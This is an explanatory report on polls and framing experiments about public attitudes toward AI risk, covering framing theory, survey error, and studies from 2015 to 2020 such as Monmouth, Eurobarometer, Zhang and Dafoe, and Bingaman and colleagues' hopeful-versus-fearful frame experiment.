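# Public attitudes toward AI risk, 2015 to 2026: what polls and framing experiments show

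## How opinion about AI risk is measured, and what a frame is

Public attitudes toward AI risk are people's beliefs, feelings and policy preferences about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. Those harms range from biased hiring software, misinformation and lost jobs to advanced systems escaping human control and ending humanity. Pollsters began to ask about them in the mid-2010s. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. They urge caution because the answers depend heavily on the wording, the sample and the date. What people picture when they are asked about AI has also changed. Someone who pictured a factory robot in 2015 may well picture a chatbot when answering the same question now.

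Polls record what people think about AI risk. Framing experiments show people hopeful or alarming messages about AI, then compare their answers to see whether the messages changed their opinions. Understanding either kind of study requires a few terms and some arithmetic.

### What a frame is

An article about software that reads X-rays can focus on cancers caught early or on radiologists put out of work. Both versions may be accurate, but they differ in their frame, a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman 2001) quotes a 1987 definition by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who called a frame "a central organizing idea or story line" that suggests what a controversy is about.

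In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing more practically, as selecting some aspects of reality and making them stand out in a text. A complete frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. In Entman's example, American foreign news during the cold war presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy. Warnings about extinction from AI have the same four parts: the problem is that humans lose control of their machines, the cause is companies racing one another, the judgement is that the race is reckless, and the remedy is for governments to stop it. An article on biased hiring software has a different problem and cause, and a much more modest remedy, perhaps an audit law. Entman thought that what a frame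 omits can matter as much as what it includes, and a reader of either the extinction warning or the hiring article would not learn about the other danger.

An optimist frame is a message that stresses what AI will improve, such as health, work or education. A pessimist frame stresses AI's dangers. An extinction frame is a pessimist frame in which AI escapes human control or ends humanity. A present-harm frame is a pessimist frame about harms that are already occurring or close, such as bias, misinformation or job loss.

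Druckman separates two things that researchers call "framing effects". In an equivalency effect, logically identical descriptions lead to different choices. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When one programme would save 200 for certain and the other was a gamble with the same expected result, 72% chose the certain option. When another group read that the certain option meant 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. In an emphasis effect, the speaker changes people's judgments by putting one relevant consideration ahead of the others. For example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently when they hear about free speech than when they hear about public safety. Almost all the competing messages about AI are of this second kind, and it is not irrational to respond to them.

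Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory* (2007), explained emphasis with a simple sum. A person's attitude is the total of the considerations that bear on the issue, each one's value (v, how good or bad it looks) multiplied by its weight (w, how much it counts at that moment):

attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Suppose someone rates AI's medical promise at +4 and its threat to jobs at −4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their attitude is 2.8 − 1.2 = +1.6. If an article about lay-offs brings jobs to mind more readily and so reverses the weights, their attitude becomes −1.6, even though they have learned nothing new and neither rating has changed. An article can only shift weight in this way to a consideration that is already in memory, which is a difficulty with AI. For a reader who has never heard that AI might escape control, an extinction frame both introduces that consideration and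 emphasises it. An experiment that shows people one article cannot separate the effect of the new information from the effect of the emphasis.

In this report, a framing effect is the difference in answers between people who were randomly shown different frames. Public debate usually includes more than one frame, so some researchers study competitive framing, in which the same person sees opposing frames.

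A party cue is a signal from party leaders about what position supporters should take, and it need not include a reason. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse described how quickly such simple information spreads. After the Democrats nominated John F. Kennedy in 1960, the news that he was Catholic reached almost the whole population and affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics. Vaguer information about which party served which social class had not spread as far. "Our side is against it" is about as short, so a party cue on AI could reach people whom no argument about AI has reached.

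### Belief, worry, salience and policy support

Polls often fail to separate belief, worry, salience and policy support. Belief is how likely a person thinks a harm is, and worry is how much the prospect troubles them. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, though Entman uses the word to mean prominence in a text. Policy support is whether they want a given rule.

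Ruth, a hypothetical nurse, puts the chance that AI does grave damage to society in her lifetime at one in three, so her belief in the risk is high. But she rarely thinks about it and doesn't worry about it. When asked to name the country's most important problems, she lists rents, hospital staffing and crime, so AI has no salience for her. When asked whether companies should have to test powerful models before release, she immediately says yes, because it sounds sensible and she gives up nothing by agreeing. Her brother thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely but dreads it, and he opposes the testing law because he trusts the government even less than the companies. A newspaper could truthfully count Ruth either among people who expect serious harm from AI or among those who are not worried.

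Dreksler and colleagues similarly separate what people think, how they feel and what they do. They find that the vast majority of questions in the database concern what people think, so there is less evidence about feelings and even less about behaviour. The distinction also matters for experiments, because a frame might raise Ruth's estimate of the danger without changing her priorities.

### Experiments and effect sizes

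A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different texts or questions and compares their answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the texts. One group, the control group, usually reads something neutral or nothing. Without it, a difference between readers of an optimist frame and readers of a pessimist frame is hard to interpret, because either text, or both, could have shifted opinion.

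Imagine that 500 people read an extinction frame and 500 read about gardening, and that all of them then rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10. The gardening group averages 5.0 and the extinction group 5.5. Whether half a point is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway. If the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation) is 2.5, then

effect size = (5.5 − 5.0) / 2.5 = 0.2

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels can mislead. If answers follow a bell curve and half of the control group counts as "worried", an effect of 0.2 raises that share to about 58%, an eight-point change that would make a headline. If 10% of the control group holds a view, the same effect raises that share only to 14%.

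Even two groups that had read the same thing would differ somewhat by chance. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the half-point difference is about 0.3, so the true effect is plausibly between 0.2 and 0.8 points on the worry scale. With 100 in each, the margin is about 0.7, so the true effect could plausibly be zero.

Ordinary polls have the same problem. A random sample of 1,000 that splits evenly has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The margin for a change between two such polls is over 4 points, and many reported shifts in opinion about AI are smaller than that. The margin for a gap between 300 Democrats and 300 Republicans is about 8 points.

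### Who answers the survey

The margin of error covers only the error that comes from random sampling, and it assumes that respondents were sampled at random. A probability panel is a survey panel that recruits by random sampling, in the United States mostly from lists of home addresses or telephone numbers. Members of an opt-in panel volunteer, often for small payments. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compared three panels of each type and found that the average error of the opt-in samples was about twice as large. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that the comparison included 29,937 American adults, all interviewed in June and July 2021 with a common questionnaire. Pew runs one of the probability panels in the comparison.

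Much of the trouble with opt-in polls comes from people who don't answer the questions sincerely. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* explains that anyone can join an opt-in panel and collect a reward for each survey, so some people click through as many as they can. They tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions whatever the subject, and they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers look hard for such respondents. SSRS, a survey firm that sells access to its own probability panel, warns in *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help detect bad* that AI-powered bots can now open many accounts and take hundreds of surveys a day.

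Polls overstate rare opinions the most when some respondents say yes to everything. If 10% of a sample does this, a view that half the public holds will come out at 55%, which is tolerable, but a view that 3% hold will come out at nearly 13%. A similar error probably explains a December 2023 poll by *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov, in which one in five young Americans appeared to believe the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the result almost certainly wrong. Opt-in poll figures for extreme views of AI among young people deserve the same suspicion.

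Careless respondents distort experiments less than they distort polls, because random assignment spreads them evenly across the groups. They mostly shrink the measured difference between groups. If one respondent in ten clicks without reading, a true gap of 0.5 points would be measured as 0.45.

### Answers without opinions

Even an honest, randomly chosen respondent may have no opinion to report. Converse had data from Americans who answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If we assume that each person either always gives the same answer or guesses, then 6 of the 20 have a steady answer and 14 guess, 7 of whom match by luck.

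Converse had a further reason for this harsh reading. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their second answer should have predicted their third better than their first did, but it predicted no better. A public made up of a firm core and a large remainder answering at random would produce this pattern. For one question, on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, the fit was almost perfect. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes, a term still used for answers made up on the spot by people with no settled opinion.

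Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, also found that survey answers were unstable. Only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer six months apart, when chance alone would have produced about 30%. Converse had explained such instability by saying that people had no opinion on the issue, but Zaller and Feldman thought most people had several conflicting ones. In their view, people have reasons on both sides and answer from whichever come to mind, including any the questionnaire has just raised. In a famous cold war experiment, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, but the figure was 73% among those first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. That difference is hard to call random, because the earlier question brought fairness to mind and pushed people in one direction.

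Questions about AI can draw both stable and unstable answers. Converse found that opinions were most stable on subjects close to people's lives, such as jobs and race, and least stable on remote or abstract ones. People should therefore give more stable answers about losing their jobs to software than about whether advanced AI will be controllable. Wording should matter more for the second question, as pollsters found when they asked about extinction in 2023. Converse also found stable answers among people with a particular interest in a subject, so opinion about AI should become more stable as AI becomes part of ordinary life.

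### Large effects or small ones

Zaller and Feldman's theory implies fairly directly that frames should move opinion about AI a great deal. When someone who has thought little about AI reads a vivid article, most of what comes to mind about the subject afterward is from the article. If this is right, whoever describes AI to the public has considerable power over what the public appears to want.

The same theory also gives reasons to expect framing to have little effect. A consideration that comes to mind because it is recent will soon be replaced by newer ones, and a person who hears both sides can draw on both. People may also judge AI by older, firmer attitudes toward employers, technology companies or government, which one article will hardly shift. Zaller later conceded that the model in his 1992 book, in which opinion largely follows elites, overlooks some attitudes that are harder to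 shape.

Research on other political subjects is consistent with both views. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects where frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. If AI is unusually open to framing, a single message should produce effects of around 0.5 or more, and much of the effect should remain after an opposing message and a few weeks' delay. Effects of 0.2 or less that disappear by the follow-up survey would favour the sceptics, as would national polls that barely change during a year of alarming news.

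## 2015 to 2019: the first polls and the first public warnings

In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could be mankind's "biggest existential threat". He compared the builders of AI to the man in the story who summons a demon, sure that he can control it. Kedmey (2014) reported the speech for *Time* in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, has a longer extract, in which Musk also proposes "some regulatory oversight" at the national or international level.

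In early December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported that he was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak. The article also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" and AI to solve many of the world's problems. So some of the first readers to see AI framed as an extinction risk also saw it framed optimistically in the same article.

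In January 2015, AI researchers published a calmer open letter about the safety of their own field. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Musk and Hawking signed too. The letter's summary, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely".

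### What Americans answered

Thirteen days after Hawking's interview, YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) reported that 27% of Americans said AI probably would bring about the end of humanity, while 50% said it probably would not. Among people under 30, 38% said it probably would, compared with 17% of those over 65.

YouGov's headline was about worry, although it had asked respondents what they believed. Monmouth University asked about worry a few months later, in a telephone poll of 1,005 randomly chosen adults from 30 March to 2 April 2015. It found that 44% were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, while 55% were not. Young people were, if anything, slightly less worried than older people (42% of those aged 18 to 34 and 49% of those 55 and over). Perhaps young people found the end of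 humanity more plausible without being more worried about it. It is also possible that insincere answers from young respondents, a problem in opt-in panels, distorted the YouGov figure.

Monmouth's respondents were pessimistic about more than extinction. 72% thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 54% thought they would hurt the quality of life. Majorities disliked the idea of driverless delivery trucks, robotic nurses, AI in charge of nuclear plant safety and armed drones that choose their own targets. The one use they approved of was sending machines to do risky jobs such as coal mining, which 76% called a good idea.

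The poll gives little support for the idea that Musk and Hawking caused these fears. Among the 35% of respondents who had heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI, 47% were worried about human existence, compared with 44% of those who had heard a lot. This comparison is rough, because the well informed were more often college graduates, who worried less, and this could hide a small effect of the news. Much of the pessimism also predated their warnings. When Cambridge Reports asked in 1987 what AI would do to society, 39% of Americans expected more harm than good and 20% expected more good than harm. In 2015 the figures were 42% and 11%, and the share expecting equal amounts of both had risen from 29% to 43%.

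Monmouth's wording and question order may have encouraged pessimistic answers. The interviewers described AI as "computers being able to think for themselves", and in the published questionnaire the item about human existence comes right after the ones on armed drones and nuclear plants. If people answer from whatever is on their minds, as Zaller and Feldman thought, those earlier items could have affected their answers about AI. Answers also depend on the alternative offered. In a CBS News telephone poll of February 2016, two out of three Americans said human intelligence was a greater threat to humanity than AI, and 30% chose AI.

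### Robots and AI in Europe

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) notes that much of the early research took place in Western, English-speaking countries. The main exception was the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular public opinion survey, for which interviewers visit randomly selected people across the European Union. It covered robots years before it covered AI. In 2012, 70% of EU citizens had a positive view of robots (European Commission, 2012).

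Eurobarometer interviewers began with a description very unlike Monmouth's. According to the wording quoted in Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, a robot was a machine that "can assist humans in everyday tasks", for example as a co-worker on the factory floor, a cleaner or a rescuer in disasters. That is close to an optimist frame, which probably helps explain why Europeans sounded much more positive than Americans. But Europeans' views became less positive over time. Gnambs and Appel compared 80,396 people in 27 countries who took part in 2012, 2014 or 2017, and found that the average view of robots on a scale from 0 to 9 fell from 6.20 to 6.01 and then to 5.79, a total effect size of −0.21. The description cannot easily explain this decline, because interviewers read out a standard one in each wave.

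A change of that size would be small in an experiment, but this one happened without anyone trying to produce it. Gnambs and Appel note that deliberate campaigns to change attitudes have an average effect of about 0.22. Comfort with having a robot assist at work fell the most, by 0.30, and nearly all of that drop came after 2014. Comfort with surgery by a robot rose slightly. Worry about jobs fits this pattern better than fear of extinction, which would be unlikely to make people more comfortable with robot surgery.

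Most Europeans still approved of robots but thought they needed careful management. In 2014, 72% said robots were good for society (down from 76% in 2012), 70% said they steal people's jobs, and 89% said they need careful management, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. By 2017, the survey statements covered AI as well as robots. Innovators Magazine's *Robots prove popular with Europeans* reports that 68% called the two good for society and 88% agreed that they require careful management.

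### What newspapers printed

American newspaper readers in these years probably saw more good news about AI than bad. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots. They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and to mark which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

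Even so, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The fear that AI would harm work also became more common, as did the hope that it would improve healthcare. The evidence for the tripling is weak, because loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years and a single worker's vote was enough for a paragraph to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it selected did not express the fear.

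Fast and Horvitz use *Times* coverage as a proxy for public opinion, and support this by showing that talk of losing control also rose on Reddit between 2010 and 2015. The Monmouth poll casts serious doubt on that assumption. In the spring of 2015, the *Times* was printing mostly optimistic articles about AI, but Americans who expected more harm than good outnumbered those who expected more good than harm by almost four to one. Evidently, newspaper coverage can show which frames were available to readers without showing which ones they accepted.

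Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found a similar balance in five major American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Most articles on AI were about business or technology, and they discussed benefits more often than risks, but they generally described the risks more specifically. This may partly explain why readers were less hopeful than the coverage, since a lorry driver with no job is easier to remember than a general promise of efficiency. That is a guess, because the study looked at articles and not readers. *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, an automated analysis of 3,098 news items, found that AI became a common subject in the mid-2010s and that the coverage grew more critical later in the decade.

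In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of the British public on eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. The best-known narratives were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots.

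### The American survey of 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the most thorough survey of the period in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, and hired YouGov to question 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. They publicly registered their analysis plan and weighted the answers to match the adult population. The survey contained several experiments, including one on messages about an arms race with China.

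Respondents first read a short definition of AI with five examples of its uses, picked at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. Of these respondents, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% didn't know. Other pollsters of the time got more positive results by asking different questions. In a Northeastern University and Gallup survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on life and work over ten years and 23% expected a negative one, with no one counted as neutral.

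Support varied widely by education, income and gender. It was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with no education beyond high school; 59% in households earning over $100,000 and 33% in those earning under $30,000; and 47% among men and 35% among women. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the less enthusiastic groups hold the jobs most at risk from automation, which would give these answers a more stable basis than recent news coverage.

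Zhang and Dafoe then asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Respondents were divided on whether to build it, with 31% in favour and 27% against. Asked about its effect on humanity, 5% said extremely good, 21% good on balance, 22% bad on balance, and 12% extremely bad, an option that mentioned possible human extinction.

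Yet AI ranked near the bottom of 15 global risks, defined as events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each respondent rated five of the 15. Some of the average ratings, from the Center for the Governance of AI's appendix, are below.

| Risk | Likelihood within 10 years | Impact (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
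| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest likelihood score among the 15 risks, and only climate change had a lower impact score. With about 600 people rating each risk, the gaps between the bottom three impact scores are too small to matter.

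The percentages are not very reliable. Together, they imply that about eight of the 15 catastrophes would happen within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people settled near the middle of the scale, where the option was 40–60%, so the ranking is more informative. AI's place in the ranking might mean that Americans did not regard it as a serious global danger, or that they did but expected the harm to come more than ten years later. The 12% who chose the extinction answer are some evidence for the second reading, because that question had no time limit.

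### How firm the answers were

In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82% of American respondents agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management, and 6% disagreed. Agreement was nearly the same across the three versions of the question. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both the US and Europe. Europe's overall figure was higher, at 88%, because only 5% of Europeans said they didn't know, compared with 12% of Americans.

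Such wide agreement is rare in polling, and it arises partly because agreeing commits nobody to anything. Few people would favour careless management. The majority shrinks when a question mentions who should act. The European Commission's *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020) reports that in November 2019, 51% of Europeans said that ethical AI required public policy intervention. In the American survey, only 26% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, while 41% had that much in technology companies. Zhang and Dafoe also cite a 2018 survey in which half of Americans didn't know, or would not say, who should decide how AI systems are designed.

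Respondents' ratings of 13 problems that AI might cause are a clearer sign of weak opinions. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average importance of every problem was between 2.47 and 2.62. Data privacy was rated highest, and a failure of critical AI systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity was rated lowest. Zhang and Dafoe think people rated this failure lower because it seemed less likely, which is reasonable, but respondents gave it a 55% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years, only 12 points below privacy. The ratings also varied more between groups of people than between problems. Many respondents seem to have applied a general level of concern about technology to every item.

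Some respondents hardly read the questions. When Zhang and Dafoe asked one group which products use robotics, only 68% ticked industrial robots. Most of those asked about AI did not realise that Google Search or Netflix recommendations use it. A tenth of this online sample said they didn't know whether they supported AI. Only 4% of Monmouth's telephone respondents said they didn't know how AI would affect society, although a third had heard nothing of recent developments. Monmouth recorded "don't know" only if people volunteered it, so many of its answers probably didn't reflect real opinions.

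Demand for careful management has nevertheless lasted. It stood at 91% for robots in 2012, and the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 84% for AI in the workplace. A steady total can hide people changing sides, as Converse's data showed, but a simpler explanation is that people give the same answer whatever they have just read. Almost anything that comes to mind about AI, whether lost jobs, killer robots or a promising but untested medical tool, is a reason to manage it carefully. Framing could more easily change answers about whether to develop AI at all, because there are good reasons on both sides and 38% of Americans in 2018 were neutral or didn't know.

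## 2018 to 2022: the first framing experiments

In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe also ran some of the first randomised tests of messages about AI. They tested whether a short text about military competition would change the policies people wanted, and whether the word "AI" brings different things to mind than its near-synonyms. In 2020 a group at the University of Delaware compared a hopeful sentence about AI with a fearful one. In all these experiments, people read a very short text once and answered questions about it straight away.

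### Messages about an arms race with China

All 2,000 of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A quarter read nothing more. The rest also read one of three messages, printed in full in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. The nationalist message urged the government to spend much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush out military AI that they could not control, and ended with Elon Musk calling the competition the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated this warning word for word, but ended with Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but also thought that researchers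 could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

| Message | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War-risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
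| Common-humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on attitudes toward military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports this effect as a 27% decrease in agreement. Agreement fell by only three percentage points, so the 27% may be a proportional fall in the average score. The published percentages imply that the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43 on the survey's scale from −2 to 2, an effect size of about 0.16.

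Even that small effect is uncertain. With three messages and two policies, there were six chances to find an effect. If none of the messages had worked, there would still have been about a one in four chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% test. The common-humanity message adds to the doubt because it repeated the warning but barely changed the average. Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled the warning, Musk's mention of a world war may have caused the effect in the other message, or the difference may have been due to chance.

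The design made large effects unlikely. The control group had already read that an arms race was starting, and each policy statement included an argument against itself. The first supported investment even if it might worsen the arms race, and the second supported cooperation even if the United States lost some of its advantages as a result. Respondents did not treat the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, where 0 means the answers were unrelated and −1 means support for one policy always went with opposition to the other. Among readers of the war-risk message, it was −0.12. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that a message about the dangers of an arms race has to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

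### What the word "AI" calls to mind

In the terminology experiment, respondents saw the word "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with no definition, and ticked which of ten products they thought used it. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* notes that all ten use AI or machine learning. But 52% thought Google Search used automation, compared with 36% for AI and 22% for robotics. For industrial robots, the figures were 65% for automation and 40% for AI.

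In the tests in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the term affected the answers for nine of the ten products. The exception was social robots, which about six in ten people ticked regardless of the term. People asked about automation ticked about one more product on average than those asked about AI.

In 2018, Americans associated AI mainly with machines that talk to people or move by themselves. Majorities classed virtual assistants, smart speakers, social robots, driverless cars and drones as AI, but fewer than half did so for translation or photo tagging. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. If so, people asked about AI leave out some of its most familiar and least frightening uses, which could make their answers more negative.

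The experiment did not test this, because it measured what people thought the words covered and not whether they approved. In another wording experiment, respondents judged whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. The question gave a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, and the choice made no detectable difference to the answers.

### A hopeful sentence and a fearful one

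In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) compared an optimistic frame with a pessimistic one. They surveyed 1,936 American adults between 17 and 27 March 2020 through AmeriSpeak, a probability panel run by the research organisation NORC. All respondents first read Monmouth's 2015 definition of AI.

One group read nothing else. A second read a "social progress" frame: some say AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A third read a "Pandora's box" frame: some say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The fourth group read both sentences in random order. The Pandora's box sentence mentions more ordinary harms as well as extinction, so the experiment can't show which of them affected readers.

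Bingaman and colleagues also randomly assigned pictures. About a quarter of respondents saw none. The rest saw either an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking humanoid robots, or film villains (a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo from the same films, and Ultron from the Avengers films). The four texts and four picture conditions made 16 groups of roughly 120 people each. To measure the effect of the text alone, the researchers compared everyone who read one text with everyone who read another, whatever pictures they saw.

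Respondents then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues reverse-scored the question about a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

| Text | People | Average support | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 469 | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 | 0.91 |
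| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 | 0.93 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 | 0.86 |

The only statistically significant difference was between the two one-sided frames. Bingaman and colleagues report an effect size of 0.17, but the published averages and spreads suggest a slightly larger one:

effect size = (2.59 − 2.41) / 0.92 ≈ 0.20

Rounding explains only part of the discrepancy, but the effect is small either way. The gap was 0.18 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.11, so the true gap was probably between 0.07 and 0.29 points on a scale that spans four points.

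Neither frame differed significantly from no frame at all. Each framed group was 0.09 points from the control group, with a margin of error of about 0.12. But if the gap between the two frames was real, at least one of them must have moved opinion. To have a four in five chance of detecting an effect size of 0.1, the researchers would have needed about 1,600 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had. The results are consistent with two equally strong frames moving opinion in opposite directions, but also with one frame accounting for nearly all of the gap, so the experiment does not show whether hope or fear is more persuasive.

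In addition to the question, everyone in the control group had read the definition about computers that think for themselves, and most had looked at pictures, some of them of killer robots.

The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but the effect of the text depended on which pictures came with it. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the social progress sentence next to the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the Pandora's box sentence next to the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that when the sentence and picture matched, each helped people interpret the other. For instance, people who read a sentence about improving lives could take Siri as an example.

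The gap of almost half a point between those two groups corresponds to a medium effect size, nearly 0.6, but it probably overstates the true effect because it compares the highest of 16 small groups with the lowest. If the texts and pictures had no effect, chance would typically still put the highest and lowest groups about 0.3 points apart. But the highest and lowest support came from the combinations of text and pictures that the theory predicts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Across the whole sample, the interaction between text and pictures explained only about 1% of the variation in support.

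Democrats, men, graduates and less religious people were more favourable to AI than others. Bingaman and colleagues found that responses to the text varied with gender and attendance at religious services, but they do not describe the direction of these differences. Responses did not differ significantly by party. A separate study by Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward tested messages tailored to people's moral values.

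Bingaman and colleagues think stronger texts might have had stronger effects. Each of their texts was a single sentence attributed to unnamed people, and later experiments with full articles produced larger effects. Their texts may also have had little effect because by 2020 many Americans had already seen machines take over the world in films and heard promises about medicine. On Chong and Druckman's account, a sentence reminding people of these things could change how much weight people gave them, but it offered little new to consider.

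### What happened when people read both

The experiment's only evidence on competitive framing comes from the group that read both sentences, and it makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the two frames cancel out. This group averaged 2.55, close to the 2.50 of the group that read neither sentence, as expected if the frames cancel out. The order of the sentences made no significant difference. But Bingaman and colleagues had predicted that readers of both would be significantly less supportive than readers of the hopeful sentence alone and significantly more supportive than readers of the fearful one alone. Neither difference was significant. The 0.14-point difference from the fearful group would probably have been significant on an ordinary test, but they used a stricter one because they were making several comparisons.

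The results also show no sign that hearing both sides made people more divided. The answers of those who heard both sides were slightly less spread out than the control group's. They should have been more spread out if supporters and opponents had moved further apart.

Showing people two opposing sentences on a screen is a fair test of how they respond to a balanced paragraph in a news story, but it poorly represents months of public argument, in which one side may be much louder. In a real debate, people hear opposing frames on different days, from speakers they trust to different degrees, and they may avoid one side altogether. They also hear arguments repeated and answered, whereas these sentences did not respond to each other. Because participants answered questions immediately after reading, the experiment can't show whether a fearful message is remembered longer than a hopeful one.

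### The frames people already had in mind

The same survey also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) sorted the answers in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly half (48%) were general remarks about technology, most often about robots. Pandora's box frames appeared in 13% of answers, mentions of science fiction in 11%, and social progress frames in 9%. Only 1% of respondents gave both a hopeful and a fearful frame.

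The fearful answers covered surveillance and lost jobs as well as catastrophe. Of the 1,936 respondents, 56 (about 3%) mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world. Far more people had agreed with such fears when YouGov and Monmouth suggested them. It seems people may accept extinction as a possibility, or even say they worry about it, without thinking of it when someone mentions AI.

News coverage had the opposite balance. In 114 stories from eight major American outlets between March and October 2020, Brewer and colleagues found a social progress frame in 55% and a Pandora's box frame in 33%. People who followed technology news more often were more likely to mention either frame. This suggests that coverage supplied material for both hopes and fears, but the public's greater pessimism must also have had other sources.

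Brewer and colleagues then looked at how opinion changed. NORC interviewed 1,205 of the respondents again in September and early October. Among people with the same initial support and similar backgrounds, those who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable to AI than those who rarely followed it. This fits the loudness hypothesis, the idea that opinion moves toward whichever frame people hear more often.

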